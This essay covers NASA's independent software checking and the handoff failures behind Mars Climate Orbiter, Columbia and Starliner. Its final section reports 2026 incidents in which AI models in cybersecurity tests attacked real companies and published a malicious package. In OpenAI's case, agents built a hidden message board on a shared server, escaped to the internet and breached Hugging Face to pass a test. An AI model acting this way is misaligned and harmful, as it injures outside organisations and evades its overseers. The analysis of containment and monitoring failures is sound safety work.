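While the shuttle program was trying to end its contract, Congress was funding a permanent facility for independent checking. A law passed in October 1991 required NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million to establish it. The program started in 1993, and its offices in Fairmont, West Virginia, were finished the following May. In 1997, the program took over management of the shuttle checks. In 2000, NASA moved it from Ames Research Center to Goddard Space Flight Center, which also develops missions.

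At first, projects paid for Fairmont's checks themselves. NASA's *Mapping Our Progress* (2003) says that from fiscal year 2004 the money came from the agency's general budget and a board set priorities among projects, so a project manager could no longer save money by refusing a review. But the same document calls the projects "customers", promises to exceed their expectations, and measures success largely by customer satisfaction, even though a project manager may be very satisfied with a checker who finds no problems.

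By 2014, the chief engineer's office was asking every NASA center what software it was developing, then identifying the projects where failure was most likely and would have the worst consequences. A board under the head of safety recommended which of these to fund.

### Projects that escaped review

Aviation Week's *NASA LACKS IV&V* reported that two Mars missions lost in 1999 had gone without independent checking because money was short, according to NASA's inspector general.

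The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), summarized in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003), later found that NASA had never given Fairmont a complete list of its software projects. Staff there telephoned the centers and searched NASA's websites to find projects, but still missed some. The Fluids and Combustion Facility, a $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station, was assessed only after the auditors asked about it, and its managers then concluded that it did need independent checking. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had managed both lost Mars missions, was exempt because its contract with NASA did not include the requirement. NASA added the requirement to the next contract, which took effect in October 2003.

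*NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014) found that NASA was by then choosing suitable projects for independent checking but could not pay for them all. NASA identified 17 projects for fiscal year 2014 and funded 13, four of them only because Congress added $7.8 million. The four unfunded projects had to accept the risk or reduce it another way.

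Part of the shortage was avoidable. Under the original grant, the university's research corporation was supposed to run the Fairmont building, but NASA had paid the corporation $82.8 million over twenty years to do so and had bought a new roof for $993,000. In 2013, NASA spent a third of the program's $37.5 million on running the facility and the program. The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years, mostly by moving its staff out.

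The auditors also criticised NASA's rules for waiving independent checks, which did not explicitly require anyone to record the risk. One communications satellite, TDRS-K, had qualified for independent checking in 2009 but received none for lack of money. Its managers arranged extra tests, but the testers had only technical independence. After launch, the software let gyroscope noise interfere with the satellite's orbital operations, and controllers had to send up a correction. The auditors said that Fairmont might not have found the fault either. But the project had not recorded it in its risk database, where engineers on similar missions could have learned from it. NASA agreed to require such records by mid-2015.

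### Findings that stayed open

NASA can also leave a fault unrepaired after checkers find it. Zelkowitz and Rus, whose research the Fairmont facility funded, examined the shuttle checkers' log from 1988 to mid-1999.

| Severity | What the issue could cause | Closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explosion, loss of control or a similar hazard | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | Failure to achieve the mission's objectives | 4 | 0 |
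| 3 | A problem the crew would notice, but no danger to them or the mission | 75 | 59 |
| 4 | A minor departure from requirements or a paperwork error | 239 | 141 |
| 5 | Poor style or difficult maintenance | 120 | 117 |

Nearly all the open issues were minor, and NASA had a good reason to wait before repairing them, though some had been open for more than nine years. Both open severity 1 issues were in the backup software, and NASA closed them soon afterwards. Closing an issue did not always mean repairing it, because checkers also closed issues that they and the developers agreed were not errors, and issues that had moved to the developers' own list of faults.

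### Budget and staff up to 2026

Fairmont had 224 people working for it in 2003 and 273 in 2014, most of them contractors. Its budget reached $43.3 million in fiscal year 2024, about 0.17% of NASA's total. The White House then proposed to cut it to $13.8 million for fiscal year 2026, according to The Dominion Post's *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (2025). That 68% cut was much larger than the 24% cut proposed for NASA as a whole, which appears in NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). NASA told The Dominion Post that it wanted to consolidate its technical authority, the engineers and safety staff who oversee requirements from outside the projects. West Virginia's members of Congress worked to prevent the cut.

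In May 2026, Goddard's acting director told staff that NASA would bring essential jobs into the civil service, starting at Fairmont, according to a message in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026). By August, Fairmont had hired 51 new civil servants, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026). At least some of them already worked there as contractors, so the facility's staff probably grew by fewer than 51. They check software for the Orion capsule and the lunar lander, among other projects. One engineer had found more than 70 issues in a planned lunar station and a nuclear-powered spacecraft.

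### Why the faults found don't give a number of accidents prevented

The 12 severity 1 errors are good evidence that independent checkers found dangerous faults that others had missed, but they don't show that the checkers prevented any accidents. NASA graded errors by how bad the result could be, regardless of how likely it was. Three of the most serious errors mattered only if the backup software took over during an aborted ascent, and in thirty years of flights no crew had to switch to it. The developers might also have found some of the faults later.

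The count could also be too low, because developers told the committee that working closely with Intermetrics had helped them avoid errors that never reached an official report. Trends are also hard to interpret. If checkers find fewer faults each year, the software may be improving or they may be examining less of it, and in 1992 NASA cut the number of shuttle functions they covered from fifteen to six.

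Estimates of the financial return on independent checking usually count savings on repairs. A mistake in the requirements is cheaper to correct before anyone has written code from it, so each early discovery counts as money saved. These estimates can show that checking pays for itself on ordinary faults, if one knows when the developers would have found them. They leave out accidents, and preventing those is the main reason for checking software in vehicles that carry people.

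Leveson's committee did consider accidents, and compared the $3.2 million contract with the roughly $2 billion cost of Endeavour, which replaced Challenger. Counting only the vehicle, the contract was worth its price if it reduced the chance of losing a shuttle by 0.16 percentage points a year:

$3.2 million / $2 billion = 0.0016

NASA flew eight missions in 1992, so this means preventing one loss in about 5,000 flights. That requirement seems low for people who had found 12 severity 1 errors in four years, and counting the crew's lives would lower it further. The committee thought the cost was clearly justified, but it also said that nobody could accurately assess the risk of a software accident, so its view of the benefit remained a judgement.

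The shuttle's flight record can't show whether the independent checks made flights safer. Software caused no shuttle losses in the 25 flights before Intermetrics began the checks or in the 110 flights after. When *n* flights pass without a software-caused loss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such losses is about 3/*n*. That limit is 12% per flight for the earlier period and 2.7% for the later one. If the checks prevented one loss in every 5,000 flights, or 0.02%, the effect would be far too small to detect in so few flights.

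NASA picks its riskiest projects for checking, so they could fail more often than unchecked projects even if the checking works well. Comparing the two groups would therefore mislead, though it would give more data. A fairer comparison would use projects close to the funding cut-off, such as the four that missed out in 2014 and the four saved by extra money from Congress. NASA would need many years of such cases and a record of what later went wrong in the unchecked projects. The auditors found that it had not been keeping such a record for TDRS-K.

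## Handoff gaps at NASA: parts checked, whole unchecked

Intermetrics was responsible for checking how IBM's shuttle software worked with Rockwell's, but some other NASA projects had nobody in that role. NASA's accidents involved three kinds of handoff gap.

An interface assumption is something one team takes for granted about what another team supplies, and that neither team verifies. A whole-system hazard appears only when the parts work together, so every team can test its own part thoroughly and still miss it. A fading warning loses numbers, caveats or urgency as it passes from the person who noticed the problem to the person who could act on it.

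Different handoff failures need different remedies. Running one team's output through the other team's tools will expose a false interface assumption, but it won't help a manager who has received a softened warning. Reorganising the teams won't prevent a mistake that a single team would also have made.

### Mars Climate Orbiter and the wrong units

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to watch the Martian weather and relay signals from a lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California managed the mission and calculated the spacecraft's path. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter fired its main engine, passed behind Mars and never reappeared.

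The Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning wheels to keep itself pointed in the right direction. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array made the wheels build up momentum, and small thrusters had to fire now and then to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know how strong each push had been. According to the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999), a program on the ground recorded the pushes in a file in pound-seconds, although the written specification called for newton-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so if the thrusters delivered 44.5 newton-seconds, the file contained the number 10, and the navigators read it as 10 newton-seconds.

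The two organisations had agreed on the correct units, but the programmers didn't use them. The navigators assumed they had, and the board saw no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end.

The navigators were also wrong about how often the thrusters would fire. The original plan was to flip the orbiter every day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out. Systems engineers later dropped the flip as unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The extra firings probably turned a survivable error into the loss of the orbiter, which arrived about 170 km too low. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, the same confusion of units with the expected number of firings would have put it only 12 to 17 km too low.

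For the first four months, the navigators couldn't use the thruster files because of formatting errors, so they relied on e-mails from the contractor about when the thrusters were firing. They began using the corrected files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that the numbers didn't fit. They couldn't tell how large the discrepancy was, because they measured the orbiter's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal. That shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways.

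Doubts continued through the spring and summer. The navigators calculated the course in three ways, and the version using only Doppler data kept putting the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did. They tried to resolve the discrepancy by e-mail. The project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies would have assigned someone to find an answer, but the navigators didn't use it properly and some people on the mission didn't know what it was for.

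The orbiter was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars. During the last week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The orbiter could survive down to about 80 km. People discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise its path, but nobody had prepared or tested one. Later calculations with the right units gave a height of 57 km.

The navigators had puzzled over the discrepancies for five months when they consulted the spacecraft engineers on 27 September, four days after the loss. The factor of 4.45 that explained the discrepancies was found two days later.

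The board listed eight contributing causes. The right-hand column below is a judgement about each, and not the board's.

| Contributing cause | Would one undivided team have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody detected the errors in modelling the thruster firings | Probably, if the people who wrote the file had also used it |
| The navigators did not know the spacecraft well | Largely, since a separate navigation team had worked on its development |
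| Nobody carried out the emergency manoeuvre | No, because nobody had prepared it |
| Systems engineers did not manage the change from development to operations | Yes, if the developers had stayed on |
| Parts of the project communicated poorly | Partly, though the navigators were also isolated from their own managers |
| There were too few navigators | No, since one operations project was running three missions |
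| Staff had too little training | Partly |
| Checks did not adequately cover the ground software | No |

Merging the teams would have addressed perhaps half the items on the list. It would have given the navigators someone to ask, but two programmers in the same room can still confuse pounds and newtons, and a merged team with one overworked navigator might also have missed the mistake.

The teams could have caught the error without merging. They could have run a thruster firing of known strength through the contractor's program and checked whether the navigators' software read the result correctly. The orbiter's own software used the right units and sent its calculations to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn of those data until long after launch. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* that "the problem here was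 not the error" but the failure of NASA's engineering and checks to detect it.

A month after the orbiter was lost, the board visited its sister mission, Mars Polar Lander, and found that team members had become defensive with one another, which was making communication worse.

### Columbia and the office that left out the orbiter

The foam that destroyed Columbia came off the external fuel tank and hit the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. Separate offices managed the tank and the orbiter, and neither part was obviously dangerous by itself. A tank that lost a piece of foam could still deliver its fuel, and the panels on the front edge of the orbiter's wing met their original specification, which required essentially no resistance to impact.

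That specification made sense only if nothing hit the wing. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports that NASA had rules against shedding debris but had not met them on any mission. Foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with clear enough pictures to tell. The danger came from combining a tank that shed foam with a wing that nobody had designed to withstand it.

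NASA's Space Shuttle Systems Integration Office handled every part of the shuttle except the orbiter. The Orbiter Office usually sent no representative to the Integration Office's control board meetings, and its staff contributed only when asked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) adds that the Orbiter Office did many of the integration tasks itself and that its managers outranked their counterparts in the Integration Office.

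No one in the shuttle program's management was responsible for assessing risk across the whole vehicle. Individual offices analysed hazards in their own parts of the shuttle, and the board could not find a process or database that combined their results. The board concluded that in two decades NASA had made little or no progress towards a detailed, independent analysis of risk to the shuttle as a whole.

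Responsibility for foam loss shifted between the Orbiter Office and the tank office at Marshall Space Flight Center, and sometimes NASA didn't record the loss as an anomaly at all. That happened in October 2002, when a large piece came off the same part of the tank as on Columbia's last flight. NASA told the tank project to find and correct the cause, but the deadline was after the next launch and then slipped until after Columbia's. The assignment was about why foam came off the tank, so the project could have completed it without determining what a piece that size would do to a wing, a question that involved both offices' hardware.

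In 1996 NASA began handing much of the daily work on the shuttle to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, which made the boundaries harder to follow. The contractor took on "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA kept "insight", which meant following the work through reviews and statistics. Having one main contractor simplified some things, but experienced engineers changed jobs and NASA came to rely on the contractor to identify problems. The board thought the agency had not prepared for the extra layers of management.

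No single team could have run the shuttle, so the realistic alternative was one office with the duty and authority to analyse the whole vehicle. That office could have ordered an impact test years before the accident. The board's tests afterward showed that foam could do anything from cracking a wing panel to making a hole 16 by 17 inches across.

It is less clear whether an integration office would have asked. NASA knew that foam hit the orbiter, and over the years had reclassified these strikes from a serious concern to an "accepted risk". An office staffed by people who shared that view might have accepted the risk too. The lack of an office explains well why nobody had done the analysis, but not why so few people in charge were worried.

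### Starliner: gaps between tests and between organisations

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first flew in December 2019, without a crew, and did not reach the station. It had copied the time from its rocket too early, so its clock was wrong by hours. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that, as a result, the guidance software could not calculate when to fire the engines for orbit, the thrusters fired far too often and used up much of the propellant, and ten thrusters failed.

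John Mulholland, who managed the program at Boeing, told reporters in February 2020 that his team had tested the software in segments because a complete run from launch to docking took about a day. The test with the rocket ended when the capsule separated from it. Continuing that test to the next engine burn would have revealed the mistake.

A second fault would have made the thrusters on the discarded module fire in the wrong pattern after the capsule's two modules separated for the descent. A Boeing executive told GeekWire and other reporters that the discarded module could have bumped into the crew module. Engineers found and corrected the fault during the flight.

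Boeing's trouble came from dividing the tests, even though it was responsible for testing both sides of the break, so an undivided team would not have been enough. A team that builds and checks everything itself can still leave an interface assumption untested if it stops one simulation where the next one starts.

Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, went wrong for other reasons. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, leaving it unable to move forward to dock. Controllers recovered four and the crew docked safely, but NASA brought the capsule home without the crew. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation that blamed organisations as well as hardware. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigation identified three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach at the start of the program, Boeing's inadequate integration of the spacecraft's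 systems, and a wish for two working suppliers, which led managers to accept more risk.

The clearest finding about divided responsibility concerns NASA's hands-off approach to Starliner, which investigators said left gaps in "end-to-end verification, validation, and interface management" (Zimmerman, *NASA on Starliner*). Under the agreements, NASA's engineers could not give feedback during key stages of the design, or insist on an answer to the feedback they did give. NASA nevertheless had to certify the finished spacecraft as safe for people. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that the agency had lacked the knowledge to do that confidently (*Message from Jared Isaacman*, 2026). He also said that NASA had applied "insight versus oversight" inconsistently (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). The shuttle contract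 had used the same two words for dividing the work between NASA and a contractor.

A reader's comment on Zimmerman's post quotes the investigation on one requirement that was missed in this gap. Starliner had to be able to leave orbit even after two failures in its propulsion system. Its design had never met that requirement, and nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the crewed flight.

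NASA also did not use its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, and so did not fully analyse the failures in the simulations, according to NASA OIG's June 2026 audit, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The auditors thought that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience.

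The investigators found that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed, and thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA knew about the danger but accepted the risk without resolving it. That was a poor decision, and NASA didn't need more access to Boeing to make a better one, so it is hard to blame the division between them.

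The other problem is SpaceX, which developed its capsule under the same commercial model, obtained certification in 2020 and had flown 12 crewed missions for NASA by the time of the audit. Zimmerman concludes that the fault was Boeing's and that closer supervision is the wrong lesson. Two companies are a very small sample, and a hands-off customer may get good results from a supplier that integrates its own systems well. But this means NASA's arrangement left the outcome dependent on the supplier, which is a weakness when the customer has to certify the result.

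### How the foam warning lost its force

A warning can fade without anyone being dishonest. Suppose five people pass it on in turn, and each keeps its most important caveat 80% of the time. The chance that the caveat reaches the last person is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Columbia's crew depended on a chain like this in January 2003. On the second day of the flight, the specialists who review launch film saw foam hit the left wing, the largest strike they had ever seen. They accurately estimated the foam's size, speed and origin, and warned that it could have hit either the heat-resistant tiles or the panels on the wing's front edge. That day they sent a report and a video clip to engineers, contractors and shuttle managers. The board later judged that this was enough information to determine how the strike had affected the wing, even without better pictures.

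A Debris Assessment Team of NASA and contractor engineers then studied the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the team was well led and had enough expertise for the problem, but described its charter as "fuzzy". No mission manager took charge of the team's work or formally asked its leaders how it was going. The board thought the team's poor connection to the managers was the most compelling reason for the bad communication that followed.

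To estimate damage to the tiles, a Boeing analyst used Crater, a program the analyst had little experience with. The people who knew most about the shuttle's heat protection worked at Boeing's site in Huntington Beach, California, and took no active part in interpreting the results. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, but the engineers discounted this because they judged that the tile's dense bottom layer would stop the foam. For the wing panels, they relied mainly on judgement and experience.

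Crater's test data came from much smaller pieces of debris, which gave the team good reason to distrust the model but should also have made them less sure of safety. Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his work on presenting information, later criticised the slide on which the team showed this. According to the title, the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model tended to overstate damage, which would have reassured anyone who read only the title. The last line showed that the foam was 640 times as large as the test piece, at 1,920 cubic inches against 3.

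The team reported to the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering group that supported the flight, which reported to the Mission Management Team. According to Spaceflight Now's list of the findings, the analysts never fully presented their assumptions and uncertainties to either group. Their briefings left out damage to the wing panels, although everyone knew the foam could have struck them, and no manager asked about it. Both meetings focused on whether there was a "safety-of-flight issue", with little discussion of how the analysts had reached their answer. The managers met five times during the 16-day mission, although their rules called for daily meetings.

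The engineers had wanted better evidence, and three separate requests went forward for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which US government equipment could have taken. The Debris Assessment Team sent its request through the engineering department at Johnson Space Center instead of the usual mission channel, and managers took it for something the engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. The managers asked who was requesting the pictures and whether anyone had a "mandatory requirement" for them. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures could be.

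Managers decided not to seek images. They did not mean this as a direct or final answer to the Debris Assessment Team, but the team never realised that. Because each side had misunderstood the other, the request went no further, though it might have deserved reconsideration. The same managers' doubts stopped all three requests, so three gave little more protection than one.

Managers also required the engineers to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. The difference matters most when evidence is scarce, because requiring proof of danger lets work continue where requiring proof of safety would stop it until engineers found out more. On Columbia the rule was also circular, because the engineers needed pictures to show how serious the damage was but had to show it was serious to get them.

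The Rogers Commission found that NASA had asked a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch Challenger, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recalled. Some of the people interviewed about Starliner's 2024 flight felt that NASA had repeated this mistake. They said NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe to bring the crew home, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe, according to The Space Review.

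A single team might have put the Huntington Beach experts beside the inexperienced analyst, and its request for pictures would not have gone astray. But the division explains less here than it does for Mars Climate Orbiter. Managers received the film specialists' report on the second day. They already believed that foam could not endanger a flight, and a trusted expert told them early on, without any analysis, that they were right. They would probably have believed the same thing if they had run a single team.

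It is also uncertain how much a clear warning would have achieved. NASA rated a repair in orbit as high risk. If managers had been certain of catastrophic damage before the seventh day, they might have been able to prepare the shuttle Atlantis in time to rescue the crew.

### Schedule pressure, past success and weak engineering

Investigators of all these failures also found causes that had little to do with boundaries between teams, the first of which was pressure of time and money. The shuttle program had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA headquarters was determined to launch a section of the space station on 19 February 2004, and during Columbia's flight managers worried about what the foam strike would do to the launch schedule. For 41 of the 60 months before Starliner's crewed flight, the planned launch was no more than six months away, because managers kept postponing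 it a little at a time. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board noted in its second report that NASA ran the mission under a policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper".

Pressure explains the Columbia decisions well, but it explains the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter less well. The orbiter's navigators were overworked, yet they had spotted the discrepancy five months before arrival. They lacked a fact that engineers in Denver could have given them. More staff would have helped them analyse the problem, but talking to those engineers would have been quicker.

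Overconfidence from past success is a stronger alternative explanation for these failures. Many people at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory felt that "Orbiting Mars is routine". NASA trusted Boeing because of its record, and shuttle managers had seen foam come off many times without losing a crew.

They were drawing more comfort from this than the numbers allowed. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of four flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank, and all four had landed safely. If each such event had a probability *p* of destroying the shuttle, the chance of four safe landings was (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting that equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

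*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

So four safe landings could not rule out a risk of one in two. Investigators later found two more cases in old photographs, but six safe landings still leave an upper limit of 39% on the risk. NASA had also seen many smaller pieces of foam do only minor damage, but this was good evidence only about smaller pieces.

This explanation probably fits the foam decision better than the handoff gap does. It accounts for why managers were confident before they had heard any analysis, and why the expert's reassurance satisfied them. The handoff gaps then made the mistake harder to correct, because people with doubts had no good way to reach those managers.

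Some of the engineering was also weak. Nobody properly tested the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file, nobody fired a large piece of foam at a shuttle wing panel before 2003, and Boeing did not resolve the heating of Starliner's thrusters. But it is hard to separate weak engineering from divided responsibility when the neglected test would have combined two teams' work. The tank office could test foam and the Orbiter Office could test panels, and each might have done its own work well while neither was responsible for testing foam against panels. Starliner's thrusters are different, because Boeing built both them and the spacecraft around them, and NASA knew about the heat.

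Accident reports can't show how much dividing work among teams adds to the risk, because investigators look only at the missions that failed. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia. The operations project that lost Mars Climate Orbiter was also running Mars Global Surveyor, which was orbiting Mars at the time. To estimate the added risk, someone would have to count the mistakes that divided teams caught at their boundaries as well as the ones they missed, and compare both with the record of teams that did everything themselves.

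## Handoff gaps in AI testing in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI models had attacked real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests run with some guardrails off. At OpenAI and Anthropic, important facts got lost between teams or companies. The UK institute ran its own test and deliberately chose its riskiest setting, so its case helps show how much of the trouble came from dividing the work.

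### Anthropic, Irregular and the open connection

Irregular, a security company, builds and runs tests for several AI developers. Its tests for Anthropic were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic says neither company knew this until its review in late July.

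As with the units on Mars Climate Orbiter, one side relied on an unchecked assumption about the other's work. Anthropic calls the cause both a misunderstanding between the companies and a misconfiguration, which could be different failures. In a misunderstanding, someone at Irregular might have left the connection open believing Anthropic wanted it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* suggests a simple mistake, since it says the company made the access available unintentionally. But Irregular also promises to document each exercise's set-up and agree it with customers to prevent "future misunderstandings". Trying to open an outside website from a test machine before the first run would have exposed either problem.

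The worst damage came from four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Irregular had invented a name for the fictional target that matched the company's web address. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps, but the domain was little known and the first review missed it. The model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In a third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

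Anthropic looked for such cases only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had found six bad runs in three incidents. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The first count was too low because the AI agents Anthropic used to search the records missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January, so Anthropic's tests had been putting outsiders at risk for about half a year. This incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review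 the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. Sampling is a poor way to catch something so rare. If reviewers read a random fraction *s* of the transcripts and always recognise a bad one, their chance of seeing at least one of the original six is

P = 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶

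Reading 1% of the transcripts gives a 6% chance of finding at least one attack, and reading 10% gives a 47% chance. The open connection would have been much easier to find than the attacks, because it was there whether or not a model used it.

### One supplier, several developers

An evaluator's mistake can affect every developer that uses it. According to OpenAI, Irregular told it on 29 July that its models had also been tested with a prompt that said they had no internet access, on a network that provided it. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems during an Irregular test.

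Irregular says all the later disclosures concern one issue from a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. The connection problem probably went beyond the unlucky choice of a company name.

Meta's spokesperson attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) nevertheless questioned Meta's own containment, its monitoring and the way it authorises tests with reduced guardrails. Anthropic said it would plan its repairs as if it alone were responsible. That approach is more useful because a developer can check a supplier's network whoever is to blame for the last mistake.

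### Anthropic's new rules for partners

Anthropic began strengthening its security in April 2026. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and built monitoring for the AI agents its staff used. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

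Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and someone should confirm this before every evaluation. The organisations should first have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision, and should check that each exercise has a solution. During the test, a monitor that is given the exercise's scope should alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond that scope.

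Anthropic also now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording remains a valid instruction even if someone else misconfigures the network, which would make the other sentence false, so the person who writes the prompt no longer has to rely on the person who builds the network.

Partners still check their own environments, which is a weakness. Before July, Irregular would presumably have confirmed that its machines were sealed. It also usually runs thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for extra checks. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers, and its own staff could test the connection with very little effort.

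Irregular is also expanding its manual review of what models do, setting up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and planning to recheck fictional names before each run, because people register new web addresses all the time.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

OpenAI's incident happened in its own research environment, so the gaps were inside one company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The AI agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. But they shared a server that supplied them with software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and eventually to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for ways to pass the test.

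The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a first message for other agents on the package server | OpenAI records no alert |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw an agent using the messages and saw disallowed internet access |
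| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' heavy use put the server out of action | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it |
| 5–6 July | Staff revoked credentials, blocked known weaknesses and rebuilt the server | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
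| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | Staff believed they had dealt with the problem |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI records no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had connected OpenAI with the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
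| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, then the public | Responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |

The attack came more than six weeks after the first sighting of forbidden internet access. Even when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a possible victim.

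### Why the early signals did not reach the response leaders

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives part of the explanation. The people in charge of the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed, or what it meant that agents were communicating. They had a broken server and evidence of an intrusion, so they did what a security team normally does and removed the intruder's access, closed the weakness and restored the service.

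The July responders treated the episode as a security fault, so they had little reason to call in the people who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. Someone who also knew about the May sighting might have asked why the agents kept doing this. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

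The repair failed because rebuilding the server wiped the agents' messages but could not remove what the research model behind most of the attack had learned. The security team was badly placed to see this. The model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI later found that this kind of unauthorised communication had become more serious over one of the model's training runs. Its agents had a new message board about a day after testing resumed.

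The warning got lost within incident response as well as between researchers and security staff, perhaps between one group of responders and the next. By OpenAI's account, the responders on 27 June had linked the scanning to agents that were using the server as an improvised message board. Eight days later, the leaders of the next response did not know the board existed. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes a critic who says the security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting the server, yet did not add monitoring.

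OpenAI has not explained which team saw the internet access in May, whom that team told, or why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. It says it is still reviewing how people handled the early signals. The outside investigation could not fill these gaps because its scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, mostly from 7 July onwards. The account of how OpenAI's teams acted therefore comes almost entirely from the company itself, though much of what it admits is embarrassing to it.

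### The 30-minute rule and other promises

OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. The table shows the company's progress when it published its report.

| Promise | State on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity | In development |
| Named teams that must take part in a response | To be set out in a new protocol |
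| Decision rights over pausing, isolating systems, telling outsiders and restarting | To be set out in the same protocol |
| Automated monitoring of models' reasoning during training and evaluations with tools | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers | In use |
| A pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Expected of staff |
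| A tool for halting evaluations across the company | In development |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | In development |

The technical protections were more developed than the rules about people. This matters because on 27 June the alert worked but the decision that followed was wrong.

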